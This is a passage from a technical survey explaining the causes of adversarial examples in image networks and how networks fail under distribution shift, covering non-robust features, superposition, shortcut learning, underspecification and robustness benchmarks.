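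In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training images. They started from a randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded as it did to a target image. The resulting image kept mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on such images in the ordinary way, without attacks, correctly classified 85.4% of clean test images and 48.2% of images under attack with a total change of up to 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. The training images therefore account for a good part of the vulnerability.

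Useful patterns don't account for all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that contain no useful pattern, and networks trained on them learn nothing that helps with ordinary images. Their experiments also don't explain how a network combines many faint patterns into a confident answer.

### Too few examples

Networks may also be fragile because they were trained on too few images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this can happen in a simple model of the data. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, made by adding random noise to every number in a fixed pattern, which is θ for one class and −θ for the other. The numbers in θ are typically about 1 in size, and the noise can be much larger, growing in proportion to the fourth root of *d*.

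A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. The learner uses the example as the weights, then scores a new example by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching weight and adding up the products. The pattern contributes to every product in the same direction, while the noise mostly cancels. But an attacker who shifts each number by ε according to the sign of its weight changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is large because the weights contain a lot of noise.

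Averaging the weights over *n* examples reduces their noise by a factor of √*n*. The classifier becomes robust once *n* is roughly proportional to ε²√*d*, so it needs about twice as many examples for images with four times as many pixels. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With a little less data, every method has a robust error of about one half, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

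Real training shows signs of the same problem. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that classified its CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on new images under attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with a small gap between training and test images. The researchers attribute the difference between the datasets partly to MNIST's pixels being nearly all black or white. In their second data model, where every number is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need far more data to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 does not.

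A shortage of data alone does not easily explain Ilyas and colleagues' result with relabelled images. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, a small attack exploits accidental noise in the learned weights and does not make an example more like the other class. A new network could not learn the classes from such changes, but Ilyas and colleagues' network learned them from the relabelled images.

### Rare errors that are always nearby

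Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem with neither faint patterns nor scarce data. They trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The correct label depends only on a point's distance from the centre, and the researchers could generate as many examples as they wanted.

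After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. Gilmer and colleagues still found errors using a version of PGD that returned to the sphere after every step, so the correct label never changed. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors lay on the same spheres as the training points, so adversarial examples can be the same kind of input the network was trained on.

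A sphere with many dimensions has almost all its surface close to any equator one draws. In 500 dimensions, a typical random point on the unit sphere is only about 0.045 above or below it. An error region that covers just 1% of the surface, even if it is packed tightly around one pole, has to extend down to about 0.10 above the equator, so most points are close to it. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most roughly

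Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √*n*

where μ is the error rate on the inner sphere, *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function used in randomised smoothing. At an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of less than two in a million, about 6,000 times lower. When they trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, the measured distances were close to this limit.

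Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary between the classes is always an ellipsoid. It classifies every point correctly if and only if each of its 500 coefficients lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited data, training found such a solution. With a million examples, the network again made no errors on 10 million random points per sphere, although well over half of its coefficients were outside that range. A typical point mixes all 500 directions, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, but an attacker can pick a point where they don't. Even when the network started at a perfect solution, further training lowered its average loss and produced adversarial examples within about 1,000 steps.

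The theorem applies only if a network makes some errors, and it doesn't explain where they come from. The ellipsoid network trained on unlimited data made none, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the two spheres by another method. Real photographs also aren't spread evenly over a sphere. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), concludes that the sphere bound alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

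### Features that share the same neurons

A more recent explanation starts from how networks store features. An ImageNet classifier may have to tell apart 1,000 classes using a final hidden layer of only 512 numbers. It can do so by representing each class, or any other feature, as a direction in the space of those numbers. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than that, some of them have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

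If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, the network's reading of feature *j* is

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vⱼ* · *vᵢ*), summed over all other features *i*

When features overlap, the reading for one feature includes interference, which is the sum of small contributions from the others. This interference is small in an ordinary image because most features are absent, but an attacker can switch on many at once. If 1,000 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05 and the attacker raises each of them by 0.02, the reading for "cat" rises by 1, although no single feature has changed much.

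*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed, but left open whether the result extends to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When each feature occurred more rarely, the networks stored more features and mostly became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks stored.

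In a real image network, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test whether making the network more robust changes its superposition, but not the reverse, because nobody has a way to change its superposition directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal activity down into separate features. These reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which suggests that the features overlap less. In an ordinary ResNet18, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. Both results are consistent with interference between features causing the errors, but the evidence is indirect.

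In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) isolated the mechanism in an artificial task. Each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could recalculate the true label after any change. When a network had to compress the evidence into fewer internal numbers than classes, attacks found by PGD closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had one internal number for every class, all 1,000 attacks failed. The data contained no hidden pattern in either case, so compression alone can create adversarial examples.

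On photographs, interference explained much of the attacks' structure only when the compression was severe. Stevinson and colleagues forced an image network to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes with two numbers. The overlaps between these representations predicted how an attack would affect classes other than its target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, attacks still succeeded, but the correlation was only 0.16. Networks can also compress without such a bottleneck. When the researchers increased weight decay, which keeps weights small, a layer of 384 numbers varied in only about 6 main directions and the correlation rose to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

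### The images a network is sure about

Salvatore and colleagues start from a different observation, that networks are confident about a vast number of images in which people see nothing. For a class *c*, they study the set

{*x* : *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9}

Here *x* can be any image of the right size, including static, and *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability the network assigns to class *c* for that image. The paper calls this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class.

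To sample it, they start from an image of random pixels and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the probability of the class. They reset any value that goes below 0 or above 1, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the sampled set with the participation ratio,

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one of *D* perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and *D* if they vary equally in all of them.

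For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The paper's headline comparison of 3,060 with about 20 mixes the two methods, but the gap is very large with either method. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528 and was no lower for "a photo of a bedroom" than for a string of random letters.

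Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of image space and so passes close to every image, including every photograph of something else. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of *d* dimensions at a random place in a space of *D* dimensions. Its expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²

The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 is 1/6 on average. The ellipsoid has no width in *D* − *d* of the directions, so each of these adds the full 1/6 to the expected squared distance between the ellipsoid and the point. In the other *d* directions, the ellipsoid extends towards the point by its effective radius *R*, so only the remaining distance counts.

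With *D* = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions. For one with all 3,072 dimensions, the paper reports about 50, but its formula gives about 11 with the same radii. An attack with an ε of 8/255 can cover a squared distance of at most 3, so the ellipsoid reproduces the trend but is too far from an average point to explain real attacks.

The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower in dimension and further from random images. The squared distance was about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension and fell towards zero for the highest. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. Almost all the sampled images looked like noise, but in one network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dogs and horses were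 recognisable. Those classes had participation ratios of 80 to 140. ImageNet networks showed the same overall trend.

The correlation is striking, but it doesn't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional sets, so the study can't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. The causation could also run the other way. A network that resists small changes can't have its "cat" set right next to every photograph of a dog, so making a network more robust moves these sets further from the photographs almost by definition.

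The measurements also depend on the method. If a network gives an image a 95% probability of being a cat, it gives all sufficiently similar images more than 90%, so the set of images above 90% strictly has all 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples vary, and they begin as random noise. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's. One would expect this if the search hardly had to change the noise before the network became confident. In that case, the high dimension and the short distance are largely the same finding.

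The 0.9 threshold is another complication, because robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. For a robust network, the threshold therefore selects images that get a higher probability than real photographs typically do. This could make the set smaller and more distant, whatever the reason for the network's robustness.

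### Why one attack fools several networks

Transfer is a good way to compare these explanations, because an attacker's change has to exploit something that separately trained networks have in common.

High-dimensional geometry alone can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Gilmer and colleagues proved that most points are close to an error in every imperfect network, but two networks could have their errors in different places. Salvatore and colleagues' explanation has the same gap, since a step that reaches the set of inputs one network labels "cat" may not reach another network's. Linearity explains transfer only if networks end up with similar weights, which must come from learning on similar data. Schmidt and colleagues' proof uses a single change per class, chosen without looking at the classifier, that defeats any classifier trained on too little data.

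If networks pick up the same faint patterns, an attack that alters those patterns should work on all of them. The most direct evidence from photographs comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks of five designs on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from those images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit this too, since he constructed them not to transfer and networks could not learn anything useful from them.

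In an artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks don't always transfer between networks that learn the same features. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, networks that differed only in their random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a fixed order, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. The researchers' image networks also arranged classes similarly across training runs, but the study did not measure whether attacks transferred between them. In both explanations, the data gives networks a common weakness, either by supplying the same faint patterns or by making them store features in similar ways.

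### Learning the wrong thing or learning too much

Most of these explanations are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a network that must ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image, so it should need more training images, as Schmidt and colleagues found. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together. It also reports that the dropped features interfered with others more than the remaining ones did. The sphere theorem limits how far away errors can be, whatever causes them.

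Researchers disagree about whether the fragility is in the data or in the network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a faint texture is fragile because a small change to the image reverses it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. Each group has shown that its mechanism can produce adversarial examples, but the evidence from photographs is stronger for Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features, because a network learned to classify ordinary photographs from them.

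Salvatore and colleagues object that accepting a network's reliance on non-robust features means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. This is an objection to the goal and doesn't count against the experiment. They also argue that non-robust features can't explain why the whole confident set shrinks in robust networks. That challenge is fairer, though it depends on how much we can conclude from the dimension measurements.

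The explanations imply different things about what a network has learned. If it uses faint but predictive patterns, it has learned more than its developers wanted, and its answers are reasonable given what they asked for. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes this view seriously and suggests that people may miss the patterns only because their eyesight or cognition is limited. If interference is the cause, the network may have learned suitable features but stored them in a way that lets an attacker activate the wrong one. The ellipsoid network learned the wrong rule, since most of its coefficients were wrong and only their average was right. A network that confidently classifies static as a cat has also learned something wrong, or at least far too broad, because no useful pattern in photographs requires that answer.

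The relabelled images show that, on standard photograph collections, a substantial part of what looks like error comes from networks learning patterns that do predict the labels but that developers don't want them to use. Adversarially trained networks give up patterns of this kind, which helps explain why they do worse on clean images. More photographs of the same kind would not make an ordinary network abandon these patterns, because they would still predict the labels. Developers have to discourage their use explicitly, as they do in adversarial training.

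## How networks fail when conditions change

A pattern that predicts the label in training can stop predicting it when conditions change, even without an attacker. Most photographs of cows show grass, so networks can learn to treat grass as evidence for "cow", and they often misclassify a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this a shortcut, a rule that works on test images from the training distribution but fails under other conditions.

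One network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. It could then predict pneumonia fairly well from how common it was at each hospital, while learning little about the disease.

### Why the training data do not settle the rule

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on test pictures made the same way, so those pictures can't reveal which rule the network uses. When the researchers tested it on pictures where position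 no longer predicted the label, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had been using position.

The loss did not favor shape, because two rules that give the same answers on the training examples have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Which rule the network learns depends on other things, such as its design and its random starting weights. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned this particular shortcut.

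Networks also tend to pick up simple features first. Position, for example, is easier to read from the pixels than shape, which takes several steps of computation. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks classify as an elephant. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) similarly reports that when easy features are enough to classify images correctly, networks tend to learn those instead of the "semantic features" that make up the object.

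The loss function helps explain why networks tend to rely on easy features. With the usual logarithmic loss, the size of the gradient on the correct label's score is proportional to one minus the probability the network assigns to that label. Once an easy feature has raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient is a fiftieth of its earlier size, so training does little to make the network learn harder features.

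### When the shortcut is the better rule

Sometimes the shortcut is more accurate in training than the rule the developers wanted. Suppose a network is being trained to tell cows from camels, and the background, grass or sand, matches the animal in 95% of the training photographs. The animal's shape gives the right answer in only 90%, because some animals are far away or partly hidden. Training lowers the error rate, so it favours the background.

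If the two cues' errors are independent, the cues disagree in 14% of the photographs. Only the background is right in 9.5% of all photographs, and only the shape in 4.5%. Even with both cues available, the most accurate policy is therefore to follow the background whenever they disagree, which is the same as using the background alone. More photographs from the same places would favor the same policy.

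The developers then take the classifier to a region where cows mostly stand on sand and camels on grass. The background rule is now right for only 10% of photographs, while the shape rule is still right for 90%. A network can also be badly overconfident in the new region. When both cues agreed in the old region, their shared answer was right 99.4% of the time, but in the new one it is right only half the time. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes the same pattern of confident errors where a learned correlation fails.

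*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, with colour in place of background. When colour matched the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test, ordinary training produced a classifier with 14% test accuracy. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% in both training and test.

### Identical training, different behaviour

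If several rules are equally accurate in training, chance can decide which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally good test scores (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). Those models may behave very differently in new conditions.

For example, in a standard model of an epidemic, infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Data from the early weeks reveal this growth rate but not β or *D* separately. With β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, infections initially grow at 0.2 per day, and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. With β = 1.2 and *D* = 1, the early growth is identical, but only about 1.5% of the population is infected at the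 peak.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. Their average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

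The 2.4-point spread between seeds is small compared with the average loss of 56 points, so the choice of seed explains little of that loss. But changing the seed reaches only some of the networks that the same procedure could produce, and D'Amour and colleagues describe their test as conservative.

Differences between versions were more striking in BERT, a language model. One hundred versions trained to judge how similar two sentences are all matched human scores about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They differed much more in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between those associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

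The two causes need different remedies. In the cow example, a network can become reliable in the new region only by losing five points of accuracy in the old one. When training is underspecified, a reliable network may already be among those with the best test score, but developers need extra tests or constraints to find it.

### A bound on error in new conditions

Theorists have tried to limit how much worse a classifier can get. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Developers have labelled examples from a source *S*, but only unlabelled inputs from a target *T*, where they want to use the classifier. They choose a two-class classifier *h* from a set *H*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every *h* in *H* satisfies

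ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*D̂* + 4√[(2*d* log(2*m*′) + log(2/δ)) / *m*′] + λ

The left side is the classifier's error rate on the target, and ε_S(*h*) is its error rate on the source. *D̂* measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on how often classifiers in *H* disagree with each other. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in *H*, between a pair's disagreement rate on source inputs and its rate on target inputs, estimated from *m*′ unlabelled inputs from each side.

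The square-root term allows for error in that estimate. It grows with *d*, the VC dimension of *H*, which measures how many different labellings the classifiers in *H* can produce. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined source and target error that any single classifier in *H* can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in *H* does well on both the source and the target, so training on the source can't be expected to produce one.

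To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(*h*) + ε_S(*h*\*). Adding these two terms and half the divergence to the target error of *h*\* gives the bound, apart from the allowance for sampling.

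The cow example shows how little the bound may guarantee. Suppose *H* contains only the background rule and the shape rule, and unlabelled photographs are unlimited, so the square-root term vanishes. The two rules disagree on 14% of the old photographs and 82% of the new ones, so half the divergence is 0.68. The shape rule is wrong 10% of the time in each region, so λ is 0.20. For the background rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.93, close to its true error of 0.90. For the shape rule, the bound is 0.98, though its true error is 0.10.

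Both statements are correct, but a developer who chose the rule with the lower bound would choose the wrong one. This weakness is general because ε_S(*h*) is the only term that depends on the classifier, so the bound always ranks classifiers by their old error rates.

The bound is usually looser for large networks. With a VC dimension of a million and a million unlabelled inputs each from the source and the target, the square-root term alone is about 21, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The divergence also depends on the worst pair of classifiers in *H*, even if training would never produce them. Calculating λ requires labels from the target, which the developers don't have.

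### What the benchmarks measured

Theory guarantees little about how networks perform when conditions change, so researchers measure their performance directly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 corruptions, including noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet test images at five strengths each. Networks should not be trained on these corruptions before taking the test. It measures average accuracy over the corruptions rather than worst-case accuracy.

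Some corruptions are harder than others, so for each of the 15 types, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five strengths and divide by AlexNet's total. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios, as a percentage.

| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |

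From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error on clean images fell by 45%, but error on corrupted images fell by only 23%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that corruption raised the newer networks' error by almost as much as it raised the older ones', so the newer networks did better on corrupted images, such as those with added snow, mainly because they were more accurate overall.

ImageNet-C may be too pessimistic for some uses. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, quotes the objection that the test treats the corruption in every image as new, even if the network has already processed many images with the same corruption. A camera with a scratched lens produces the same blur all day, so a system could adapt to it.

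Accuracy can fall even when nobody corrupts the images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original process. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test images. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a new CIFAR-10 test set, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

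Recht and colleagues concluded that networks scored lower on their new ImageNet test because its images were slightly harder. If the cause had been researchers tuning their networks to the old test images over the years, later networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Random sampling could explain only about one point of the drop. When the researchers selected the easiest images from their pool, the scores almost returned to their original level. Small choices in how people filter photographs had therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of research had raised it.

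Another benchmark, WILDS, uses changes that occur in real applications. In its wildlife task, networks identify animals in photographs from camera traps at locations that were not in the training data. In its satellite task, they train on images from 2002 to 2013 and classify images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is their accuracy in the region of the world where it is lowest. In a third task, they predict whether tissue contains a tumour, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied none of the training slides.

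### Accuracy on the line

The steady relationship between old and new ImageNet scores is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. They converted each accuracy to a position on the bell curve with Φ⁻¹. A straight line fitted to the converted scores explained 99.6% of the variation for the new ImageNet test, 99.0% for CIFAR-10 images in fog and 98.4% for the WILDS satellite task.

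More training data, longer training and different network designs moved models along the line but rarely off it. Accuracy on new data was usually lower than ordinary test accuracy, but predictable from it. This makes the line more useful than the theoretical bound to a developer facing such a shift, who can pick the model with the best ordinary test score.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Examples of two classes scatter around opposite centres. New conditions multiply the distance between the centres by α and the scatter by γ, and also move the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

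Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier's accuracy falls to 87.5% if it started at 95%, and to 72% if it started at 80%. The random movement hardly matters, just as random noise on an image rarely does. But an adversary who knows the classifier can choose a harmful direction, and the relationship then no longer holds.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data also breaks down without an attack. On the WILDS tumour task, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new one. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, a linear fit explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy between models. This rose to 93% when Miller and colleagues matched the noise to the way pixels vary together in real images.

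The line can even slope downwards, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can cause this. Shortcuts can have the same effect, as in the cow example, where the rule that scored 95% on familiar data scored 10% on new data.

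*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting a model's accuracy in advance fail when the test population differs in a feature that was strongly but misleadingly correlated with the label in the training data. When the researchers formed groups without such a correlation, the methods worked much better. A method's success on ordinary shifts is therefore weak evidence that it will work when a misleading correlation breaks.

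The seed experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is compatible with the straight lines found by Miller and colleagues, even though test scores in the experiment predicted almost nothing. Its 50 networks had nearly identical scores on ordinary images, while Miller and colleagues compared models of widely different accuracy. A trend that is obvious between 60% and 90% accuracy can be undetectable among models whose scores differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

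### What large and varied training sets changed

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, was the first model to depart far from the line. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow", without training on the benchmark's own images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that it reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts of ImageNet by up to 75%.

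CLIP's robustness came mainly from its training images. Captions were another possible reason, since they describe more than a single label does. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested this by training models on the same ImageNet pictures with and without captions. At the same ImageNet accuracy, both kinds had similar accuracy on shifted data, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

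One objection to that finding was that CLIP's training data already covered the test conditions. CLIP was trained on web images, which include sketches, paintings and cartoons, so a test on sketches is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs but not for CLIP. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), an early reply, removed the training images most similar to the test images and found that accuracy barely fell.

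Removing near-copies still leaves other pictures in the same style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of that pruned training set, some 11 million images, were drawings, paintings or similar renditions. They trained some CLIP models on 57 million images that a classifier had identified as natural photographs, and others on equally large sets that contained renditions. The table shows the models' accuracy on test sets after images of the wrong kind were removed.

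| Training images | Natural photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training set contained none. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger sets, which they did not test. Training on more photographs helped a little, since the model then needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings.

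This objection undermines the claim that CLIP learned to cope with unfamiliar conditions, but the improvement is still useful. For example, a model that has seen sketches is better for classifying sketches. But variety in training helps mostly with the conditions it includes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was not robust to synthetic changes or adversarial attacks, and likewise suggested that overlap with the training data may explain part of its success on natural shifts.

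### Attempts to learn stable features

Researchers have tried to make networks ignore features whose relationship to the correct label changes, instead of collecting data from every condition. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed one such method, invariant risk minimisation, in 2019. It requires training data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries. Suppose the background indicates the correct animal 95% of the time in one country and 80% in another, while shape does so 90% of the time in both. The best classifier for each country weights a cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right. Shape therefore gets a weight of 2.2 in both countries, while background gets 2.9 in the first and 1.4 in the second.

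No fixed weight on the background suits both countries, and the method turns this into a penalty. A practical version minimises

Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(*f*) + μ · (d*R*ₑ(*w* · *f*)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ]

Here *R*ₑ(*f*) is the average loss of network *f* in environment *e*, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is the rate at which the loss would change if all the network's scores were scaled up slightly. It is zero when the network is neither overconfident nor underconfident in that environment. A network that uses a compromise weight for the background is underconfident in the first country and overconfident in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both.

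Group-robust training, known as GroupDRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

min over θ of max over *g* of E[*L*(θ, *x*, *y*) | group *g*]

In the cow example, the groups would be cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The background rule gets every photograph wrong in two of these groups, while the shape rule gets about 90% right in all four. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but its maximum is over a few groups that developers have named in advance, and they can't name groups for a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

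Neither method has done well in broad comparisons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets that each contain several environments. The paper compared nine methods and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best published results.

Methods meant to handle changed conditions can fail even on a task that seems designed for them. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results for a DomainBed task with coloured digits. Colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 21.1%, group-robust training 21.2% and invariant risk minimisation 21.5%. The paper's own method scored 59.9%, so a much higher score was possible.

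Part of the difficulty is choosing settings such as the penalty μ. A penalty strong enough to make the cow classifier ignore the background lowers its accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. Comparing that accuracy is the obvious way to choose μ, but it favours a weak penalty, so the classifier relies on the background again. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

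*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that the penalties may also raise the ordinary training error, which makes networks less accurate on both old and new data. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) attribute the mixed results to a trade-off between fitting the training data and keeping the model simple. They recommend ordinary training with limits on the model's complexity, and they choose the settings by leaving out one environment at a time and testing on it. That test would at least expose a network that relies on the background, if the match between backgrounds and labels differed enough across environments.

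### Language and vision-language models

Language models can learn shortcuts from the examples developers use to refine them after initial training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to create such shortcuts. In one, 90% of the preferred answers to questions about documents include an irrelevant date, so a model might learn to add dates. In the other, every correct answer to a set of maths problems lies between 1 and 5, so a model might never guess a larger number. The date, like the grass in photos of cows, is an irrelevant feature that often appears with the right answer. The maths problems are closer to underspecification, because the data don't determine how a model should handle larger answers.

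It is harder to say what counts as a new condition for models that combine images and text, because their training data cover so much of the web. *OODBench* (2026) distinguishes between inputs from entirely new categories and inputs from familiar categories that look very different from the training images. According to the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), models that score well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts and screenshots. The survey also describes tests in which a small edit, such as changing a number in a chart, should change the model's answer but often doesn't.

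Most of these tests measure whether a model reads the image correctly. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) points out that they are a weaker test of whether the model still reasons correctly, and adds meaningful distractions to the images to test its reasoning separately.

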